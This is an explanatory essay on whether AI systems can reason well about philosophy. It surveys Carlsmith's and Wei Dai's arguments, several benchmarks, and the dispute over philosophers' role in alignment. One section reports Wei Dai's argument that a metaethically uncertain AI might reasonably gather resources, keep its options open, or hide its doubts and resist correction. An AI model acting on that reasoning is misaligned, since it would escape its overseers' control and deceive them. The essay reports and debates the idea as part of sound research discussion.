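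His main example is manipulation. A superintelligence could predict how a person would react to anything it said. It might know that the person would answer yes to one phrasing of a question and no to another, so it would be choosing the answer when it asked for guidance. To avoid manipulating people, the AI would have to apply the concept of manipulation as they would want to cases that they cannot judge for themselves.

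Carlsmith calls the philosophy he wants "human-like" because he is not sure that a correct kind exists. When people ask whether they may use pigs in medical experiments, there may be no single right way to extend their existing morality to the case. They may still want an AI to extend it their way, even if they cannot say what that way is. Teaching an AI to do this might be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it science.

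He denies, however, that people must solve the great philosophical questions now, or "meta-solve" them by finding a procedure they can be confident in. He thinks they can first build AIs that follow instructions and do not escape control, because recognising murder or an escape as wrong takes no sophisticated philosophy, and then use those AIs to work on the harder cases. Manipulation worries him more than most of the harder cases, because people will be exposed to it as soon as they work with very capable AIs. His proposals include training AIs on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, having the best human judges evaluate the results, and using "scalable oversight", a set of techniques for supervising work that people cannot judge unaided.

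Wei Dai welcomed the essay but thought it understated the difficulties. He raised five objections:

1. Human examples and evaluations are slow and expensive to obtain, and philosophy offers no ultimate standard to check them against. If AIs overtook people in most areas but lagged in philosophy, it would seem too late to stop.
2. Human evaluations do not seem safe when a superhuman AI is optimising for them.
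3. Scalable oversight has been underwhelming so far and seems to face special difficulties in philosophy.
4. AIs may not learn every important part of human philosophy in time, even if they seem competent on the surface.
5. People disagree so much that many of their philosophical views and methods must be wrong. Developers would apparently have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or have AIs reproduce the whole range, perhaps in some compromise form, and neither seems acceptable.

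A later comment added a "narrow path" out of the situation in the first objection. The AIs might realise that they were bad at philosophy and that this was a reason to pause. According to the comment, AIs would probably lack this insight by default too, but it might be easier to teach.

The main disagreement is in the first objection. Carlsmith's reason for expecting AI to be capable of good philosophy applies to an AI that surpasses people at everything. Wei Dai is worried about the period before that, when AIs may be able to design their successors but not yet reason well about what those successors should value. Carlsmith accepts that the timing could matter. He also anticipates part of the fifth objection by comparing the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow with the question of whom it should be aligned to, but he answers neither. Forethought's 2026 interview with Wei Dai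 covered the related question of whether a good future needs philosophical agreement or only well-designed institutions.

### Could alignment training damage philosophical reasoning?

Wei Dai has more recently argued that developers may make AIs worse at philosophy by aligning them. Every theory of metaethics faces serious objections, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain what values are. Some plausible theories imply that an AI should not always serve people. If there are objective moral truths, an AI should presumably follow them even when they conflict with what people want. If an agent's real values are those it would hold after ideal reflection, the AI's values may differ from any human's. An AI that takes these theories seriously cannot be certain that serving people is right, so it might reasonably prefer to gather resources and keep its options open until somebody solves ethics.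 Wei Dai thinks a wise human should do the same.

Alignment training would discourage such thoughts. An AI might become convinced that there are no moral truths, since that view fits most easily with unconditional service. It might profess uncertainty about ethics but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and hide them. Corrigibility creates a similar conflict, because a corrigible AI has to accept correction from people it can see are wrong. Wei Dai was still unsure how much weight to give the argument, but it reduced his hope for AIs that are both aligned and philosophically competent. Such AIs had been his main hope for a good future, apart from a lasting pause in AI development.

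A commenter suggested dividing the work among separate systems. One would do philosophical research without any sense of itself as an agent whose conduct was in question. Another would draw on that research to plan on behalf of people or institutions, and simple tools would carry out instructions. The commenter did not know whether the conflict would reappear in this arrangement. It might reappear in the planning system, which would have to understand the research well enough to use it and could then evaluate whether it was working for the right side.

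The argument is strongest against training that aims at complete certainty. People who are unsure about metaethics still keep their promises, and an uncertain AI could conclude that deferring to humans is the best policy until someone knows more. Whether training in practice allows an AI to reach that conclusion is an empirical question.

### Tests of philosophical reasoning

Testing a model on philosophy is hard because there are no agreed answers to check against. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers may never agree on utilitarianism, but they can often agree that a particular objection to it is strong or misses the point. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts scored each critique for qualities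 including strength, clarity and correctness, and gave it an overall mark between 0 and 1.

One of the texts presents an argument as deriving a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The critique is mistaken because that premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true. Three experts gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

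Cooper and colleagues compared how models and the main expert ranked pairs of critiques of the same text. They penalised a model for ranking a pair in the opposite order to the expert, with a larger penalty where the expert saw a larger difference. The average penalty was 0.173 for random ratings, 0.146 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model. On a second measure, GPT-5's marks differed from the main expert's by 0.208 on average, and a second expert's marks differed by 0.139. The best models of 2025 were getting close to expert level, and models have improved since.

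Both sides can find support in these results. Stronger models generally judged arguments better, as expected if philosophical competence comes with general intelligence. The researchers had worried that safety training might make models worse at questioning accepted ideas. The ranking showed no sign of this, though they did not test the effect of such training separately. But letting models "think" before answering made little difference. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this thinking mainly on mathematics and programming and that it does not carry over to philosophy, which is the gap Wei Dai predicted.

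The test also has weaknesses. One person rated nearly all the critiques. Models wrote about half of them, and these were weaker than average, so a model might score well by recognising model-written text. But the experts' ratings did not simply reflect their own opinions. When several experts rated the same 52 critiques and discussed the results, only three large disagreements remained, and they largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views of its conclusion.

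Scoring models by their agreement with experts would also penalize a model that understood philosophy better than the experts do, wherever its ratings differed from theirs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports results on one such benchmark as the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The benchmark's creators estimate that the highest achievable score is about 85, because the experts do not fully agree with one another.

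Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, compared whole answers by a language model with answers by philosophy professors. They recruited 16 philosophy scholars and students, a few of whom later dropped out, and asked them each year for questions that would best distinguish a person from a machine. Eleven professors answered one question each, and the model answered all of them. The scholars and students then marked the answers out of five without knowing who or what had written them.

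| Year | Model | AI's average mark | Professors' average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI scored higher on originality, by 3.8 to 3.6, and on philosophical depth, by 4.1 to 3.7. In interviews, though, the participants became more convinced that it could not really think philosophically. Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* that they drew sharper boundaries around genuine philosophy as they came to recognise the AI's formal competence. The blind marks suggest that they could not reliably see such a boundary in the written answers. But the study was small, and many of the raters were students. It also measured only how good the answers seemed, so an AI that was more persuasive than correct, as Wei Dai fears, could have received the same marks.

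Low scores can also be misleading. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve leading models could work from a moral principle to a verdict and set out the steps. The models did badly, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the problem came from the required format and the task's framing.

Mathematics has much better tests than philosophy. Cooper and colleagues observed in 2025 that reasoning models had recently made rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify. A program can confirm a proof that no human expert would have found, so a mathematics test can show that a model has surpassed its examiners, unlike a philosophy test that relies on expert ratings.

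*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes an attempt to bring some of this rigour to philosophy. Pensatura, a prototype Graham Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros, records each argument's premises and the objections to it, and uses the proof checker Lean on arguments it can state formally. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises. It would have confirmed that the argument about Aunt Dahlia is valid, but would not have shown whether the second premise is a moral claim in disguise.

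Peer-reviewed journals have already published AI-written articles, and AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals (Weinberg 2026, *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*). Strohmaier (2026, *AI for Philosophy*) considers many of these papers dubious but expects AI to drive a significant portion of philosophical research. Neither publication nor volume shows that AI can reach the right answers on questions where experts disagree, and there is still no good test of that ability. At the end of January 2027, a committee that includes the philosopher David Chalmers is due to announce the winners of a competition for philosophy essays generated mainly by AI. The competition should show how well AIs with some human guidance can propose arguments, at least ones the judges can follow.

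## The appeal to philosophers and the dispute over priorities

If AIs will not become good at philosophy by default, philosophers seem the obvious people to help, but few were working on AI alignment in 2019. When William MacAskill invited questions from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, Wei Dai asked one and suggested in a follow-up that this might be because philosophers did not know how many alignment problems they could contribute to. He listed the problems that had come up in his own thinking, then published the list separately as *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019).

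### The 2019 list

The list has nine headings. Four cover subjects that philosophers already study: decision theory, the ethics of infinite or astronomically large universes, the fair distribution of AI's benefits, and normativity, or what it means to say that someone ought to do something. A fifth is metaphilosophy. Under "philosophical forecasting", Wei Dai asks how a new technology or safety proposal would affect philosophical progress compared with other kinds of progress. Another heading concerns how an AI should combine the preferences of several users, or how two AIs that want to merge should combine theirs. A reader questioned this, thinking the AIs could merge however they liked. Wei Dai replied that someone has to program how they do it, and that a cautious AI might ask its user, who would then need an answer.

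Paternalism usually means protecting people from their own imprudence. Under the heading "metaphilosophical paternalism", it would mean protecting them from their own bad philosophy. Suppose everyone receives an equal share of the wealth that AI creates, and some owners, sincerely convinced that digital minds feel nothing, run millions of them in miserable conditions. The outcome is terrible even though the distribution was fair. Somebody could restrict what owners do with their shares, but would have to be better at philosophy than the owners and able to show it. Wei Dai put a question mark after this heading and left the matter open.

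"Metaethical policing" means checking alignment proposals for hidden assumptions about what moral claims are. For example, a researcher might propose that an AI should do whatever its users would want after long reflection. That makes sense if right and wrong depend on people's attitudes, but if there are objective moral truths that human reflection would never reach, the AI would miss them. Wei Dai wanted philosophers to point out such assumptions, work out what would happen under each design if a different theory were true, and encourage designs that turn out well whichever theory is correct. He thought alignment researchers were generally careful not to trust their own moral theories too much, but less careful about their metaethics.

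One commenter agreed that philosophers could make important contributions but offered a list "almost entirely disjoint" from Wei Dai's. It had three main items:

- clarifying agency and goal-directed behaviour, starting from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can often predict a thing by treating it as a rational agent;
- setting out the arguments that advanced AI is dangerous as rigorously as possible, with all their assumptions;
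- examining whether hard thinking can be split into small parts, as some schemes for supervising AI require.

Wei Dai had meant to include the third item himself. He thought the second covered much of his own list, because one of his reasons for expecting danger was that AI would probably speed up other kinds of progress more than philosophy. The commenter accepted this but had been thinking of the best-known arguments, and still gave the other items much higher priority. They also disagreed about agency. Wei Dai found it appealing to define a rational agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it, and thought this approach had proved useful in economics. The commenter thought such definitions didn't help much and that philosophers were the best people to improve on them.

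The commenter's items are closer to what AI researchers already discuss, so they would be easier to give to a newcomer. Wei Dai's list is mostly short questions without background, and a LessWrong moderator who promoted the post suggested explaining each point in more detail if philosophers got involved.

### How neglected the subject is

Four years later, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai wrote that he had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and nobody had mentioned metaphilosophy or the philosophical competence of AIs. He also described four people he knew, without naming them:

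- Person A expected the first AI of human-level generality to gain a big lead. If it was aligned, it could soon make software copies of human minds and leave the philosophical questions to them.
- Person B thought it would not be very hard to make AIs philosophically competent and had an idea for doing so, but was too busy to publish it.
- Person C kept metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other areas of AI safety.
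- Person D thought the problem important and too neglected, but felt better suited to intent alignment.

Four anecdotes cannot show how neglected the problem is, but they suggest publicity alone would not end the neglect, since all four people had already thought about the problem. Person D's reason is sensible for an individual, but if everyone who understands the problem has the same reason, nobody will work on it. Wei Dai considered funding a prize or grants himself but was not inclined to, partly because he doubted he would get any return and feared attracting people who did not think well enough.

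In 2024, an *essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy* offered $25,000 in prizes. It attracted 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Wei Dai was going to be a judge but withdrew because of timing. One of the judges, the Oxford philosopher Bradford Saad, had for some years been working on catastrophic risks from AI, including the risk that AI agents would cause catastrophes by making philosophical errors. That concern is very close to the worry that AI might be relatively incompetent at philosophy, which Wei Dai has said he doesn't think he has ever heard a professional philosopher express publicly.

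The second prize, $6,000, went to Ruthenis's essay on metaphilosophy itself. Ruthenis proposes that philosophical reasoning consists in finding concepts that divide part of the world into pieces people can study separately. Such concepts should capture whatever the pieces have in common. For instance, someone who knows what trees are like in general learns little more about one tree by counting the leaves on another. Mathematically, the low-level facts become roughly independent of one another, given the high-level concepts. Chemists' old concept of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, failed because it had to have positive weight in some materials and negative weight in others.

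The judges found the essay thought-provoking but told readers to approach it critically. David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thought it described one thing that philosophers characteristically do and that theoretical physicists also do. Another judge had reservations about this type of work because it would take so long to have any practical effect.

In October 2025, Wei Dai asked Toby Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum why so few philosophers worked on alignment. The only one he knew of was Amanda Askell at Anthropic. A few philosophers had told him that they found his 2019 list helpful, but he knew of none who had followed it up. He wrote that AI companies were together worth trillions of dollars, yet had virtually no professional philosophers to oversee or advise their alignment teams. He compared this to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists,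 and thought it was worse because physics at least has settled results that an engineer can learn. He wondered whether companies were put off by bioethics, where professional oversight had not prevented what he considered serious mistakes, such as the ban on deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. He saw that as evidence that civilisation was not ready for advanced AI.

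Ord answered that about 99 per cent of academic philosophers had never heard of these problems and would be unlikely to change their life's work if they had. He estimated that perhaps 50 engaged with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of them, he said, had not seen the list, and others did not think working on it was the best use of their time. They also lacked credible signs that people in AI wanted such work or would use it. Ord split his own research time roughly evenly between philosophical work and essays on how AI improves with scale. He suspected the philosophy was generally more important, but the essays were in greater demand and progress on them was easier to show.

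Wei Dai's complaint was somewhat overstated even then, and soon became more so. Elliott Thornley pointed out that at least a few philosophers at Anthropic already worked on alignment. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) names four philosophers at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind, and adds that Harvey Lederman is joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". One of the four, Ben Levinstein, works on decision theory, the first heading on Wei Dai's list, and is giving up an associate professorship for the job, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers.

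Nobody seems to know how many philosophers AI companies have hired. In NPR's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026), Benjamin Sutherland of The Economist said he could not get good numbers, but thought the philosophers held fairly senior positions and were writing the "constitutions" that describe how models should behave. Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) dismisses talk of an exodus from universities and puts the departures at a handful. Liang, in *Why Big AI is hiring philosophers to tackle the ethics gap*, contrasts Anthropic and Google DeepMind with OpenAI, which treats safety largely as an engineering problem. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that some academics suspect "ethics-washing", in which a company hires philosophers to look responsible.

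Judging by public descriptions, most of these jobs concern what AIs should value and how they should behave, though some of the work bears on philosophical competence. In the comments at Daily Nous, Samuel Elgin described consulting work for AI firms that involved giving a model a moral dilemma, challenging the weak points of its argument and reporting on how well it reasoned. Researchers have also built a dataset of rated arguments and software for mapping arguments. So the shortage of philosophers at AI companies is less severe than Wei Dai thought, and a few people now work on making AIs better at philosophy. His claim of neglect is strongest for metaphilosophy itself, which has so little funding that a $6,000 essay prize is notable.

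### Objections to working on it

Metaphilosophy may be neglected for good reasons. One commenter, a company founder whom another reader calls Connor, had called it too broad and doubted that there was a correct way to do philosophy, but still thought some philosophy could be better than other philosophy, just as some algorithms train neural networks better than others although none is best for every problem. A sceptic commenting on the 2019 list went further and called metaphilosophy and normativity "completed" areas. The sceptic claimed that most philosophers who look to science for their picture of the world have concluded that no argument could prove an ethical theory correct, and that people sent to work in these areas would become "sad miners" with nothing left to find.

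Another reader argued that Connor's doubt was a reason for urgency. If philosophy has no right answers, a more intelligent AI cannot discover them, so people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand the questions over. Connor thought this reasonable, but expected that more time and better coordination between people would help most in making that decision. The reply also counts against the sceptic's position, because an AI's designers still have to choose how it should reason about ethics even if no choice is provably correct.

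Connor's other objection was that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Connor expected that building a company would clear up more philosophical confusion than thinking hard in isolation. Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and who had ever succeeded that way. Connor replied that people learn best where feedback is quick and plentiful, that even physicists need particle accelerators to keep their theories grounded, and that acting in the world had helped with everything from practical decisions to understanding one's own values. Running a company can teach people a lot about themselves and others, but they will not learn from it whether a digital worker can suffer. Wei Dai also thinks philosophy is so hard because it lacks feedback, so the objection is a better reason to expect slow progress than to work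 on something else.

Wei Dai told another commenter that he wanted to know how philosophical reasoning should work, since people often fail to recognise good philosophy. His example was Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Many professional philosophers would take both boxes because the contents are already fixed, and Wei Dai thinks they are wrong. They could equally cite him as someone who fails to recognise good philosophy. A theory of ideal reasoning would have to settle such disputes without assuming one side's answer.

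Connor also thought extinction was more urgent, because humanity had to survive the next five years before it could benefit from metaphilosophy. He thought regulation, such as a legal limit on the computing power used to train AIs, could give humanity more time. Wei Dai answered that extinction was not the worst outcome. From a selfish point of view, he was a bit more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by superintelligent AI that was aligned only in a narrow technical sense. Connor considered the worst outcomes extremely unlikely and thought ordinary decent values would be enough to avoid most of them.

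Most campaigns for a pause warned that AIs might deceive people and take over. Wei Dai also worried that if researchers solved that problem quickly, or appeared to, the case for a pause would collapse while human safety problems remained. Connor agreed that a merely apparent solution would be very bad, but still thought some extra time was better than none.

Thornley, who had considered working on the questions in Wei Dai's list before choosing other work in AI safety, thought they were important but intractable. Academic philosophers already discuss many of them. A philosopher making a serious attempt at one would have to read at least ten papers, probably many more, and write at least a book's worth of text. The philosopher would probably still not be confident of the answer, and other philosophers would not accept it. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to settle the main questions of ethics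 and metaethics in *On What Matters* but convinced very few philosophers. In decision theory and in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, proofs show that every possible answer has some unpalatable implication. Thornley also saw little appetite for such work among AI researchers.

Another participant drew the opposite conclusion, that people should slow down AI until they have solved the problems if they are this hard. Thornley would have agreed if solving them first would greatly improve the future, but was more optimistic about waiting for AI assistants to help. Wei Dai conceded that working on many of the problems was probably not the best use of one more person's time. He had written the list when he still hoped that a large share of philosophers would join a civilisation-wide effort on AI safety.

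In a later discussion, a commenter accepted that some people should work on metaphilosophy but said its scope had to be dramatically smaller than solving every problem or finding a perfect standard of truth for everything. Otherwise, the commenter argued, people might set themselves an impossible task and then use their failure to justify policies with large downsides, such as a pause. Someone replied that narrowing the question too early would lead back to the strategies metaphilosophy is supposed to be an alternative to, and that the subject deserved at least one full-time researcher. The same person disliked the word "metaphilosophy" because people tend to avoid anyone who uses it. Both sides could accept a modest programme, such as studying how AIs go wrong on particular philosophical questions, though that would not solve metaphilosophy by Wei Dai's standard.

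### Legible and illegible problems

In November 2025, Wei Dai changed what he was asking philosophers to do. He had been calling for more philosophers in alignment for years, yet he felt inexplicably bad when Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character and constitution of Anthropic's AI, Claude. Wei Dai worked out why in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025).

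Company leaders and policymakers can understand legible problems and are unlikely to allow an AI's deployment while those problems seem unsolved. Wei Dai's example is an AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy an AI without solving them. Solving a legible problem can therefore do harm by removing an obstacle to deployment while illegible problems remain.

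Suppose leaders can see problem A but not problem B, and will deploy a powerful AI as soon as A looks solved. A will take six years to solve and B will take ten, so the AI will arrive four years too early. If extra researchers help solve A in three years, the AI will arrive seven years too early. But if they instead convince the leaders that B is real, the leaders will wait ten years. Wei Dai concluded that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it, and that he had really wanted philosophers to do this first.

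Readers asked Dai for examples of illegible problems. He was reluctant to give any, because people who could not see a problem would dismiss it, but he soon published a list of the ones he had tried to make legible over the years. It includes metaethics, metaphilosophy, the corruption of human values by power or manipulation, and flaws in several alignment proposals. Writing the list left him somewhat hopeless about explaining all the problems to the people who mattered. He thought it might work better to convince leaders that there were probably important problems they could not see, or to explain the problems to the AIs that would one day advise those leaders, though the second approach depends on the AIs being good at philosophy.

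Several commenters doubted that leaders would delay deployment even for problems they could see. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Wei Dai replied to a similar objection that his argument could be restated in terms of whichever problems do hold up deployment. This preserves his argument against solving such problems, though the argument then applies to fewer problems. It does not rescue his case for making problems legible, because if leaders would go ahead despite a problem they understood, explaining it to them would not make them wait. Thornley thinks explaining the philosophical problems is valuable for another reason: it makes people more likely to use future AIs to solve them.

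Another commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Wei Dai answered that people who make AIs more capable could defend their work the same way, since it also does harm only if someone deploys the result too soon or fails to secure it. He also considered a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, restating it in terms of legibility. Work on a legible problem, such as training today's models on human feedback, may build the knowledge researchers need for a less legible one, such as aligning much more capable systems. Wei Dai questioned how far this was true and asked whether there were even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

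Legibility also comes in degrees, and working on a half-understood problem may be a good way to help others understand it. One reader suggested that someone who had thought about illegible problems could go to Anthropic and explain them to its employees. Wei Dai called this a good point and hoped Carlsmith would do more of this explaining there.

Another commenter thought the idea was already implicit in a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who chose his projects partly by asking what AI companies were not yet working on. On this reading, safety researchers mostly agree on the principle but disagree about which problems leaders will notice without help. Many expect the dangers to become obvious as AIs improve, as has already happened with reports of chatbots feeding users' delusions. Wei Dai is more pessimistic about philosophical problems, and has some reason to be, because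 mistakes about them may never come to light.
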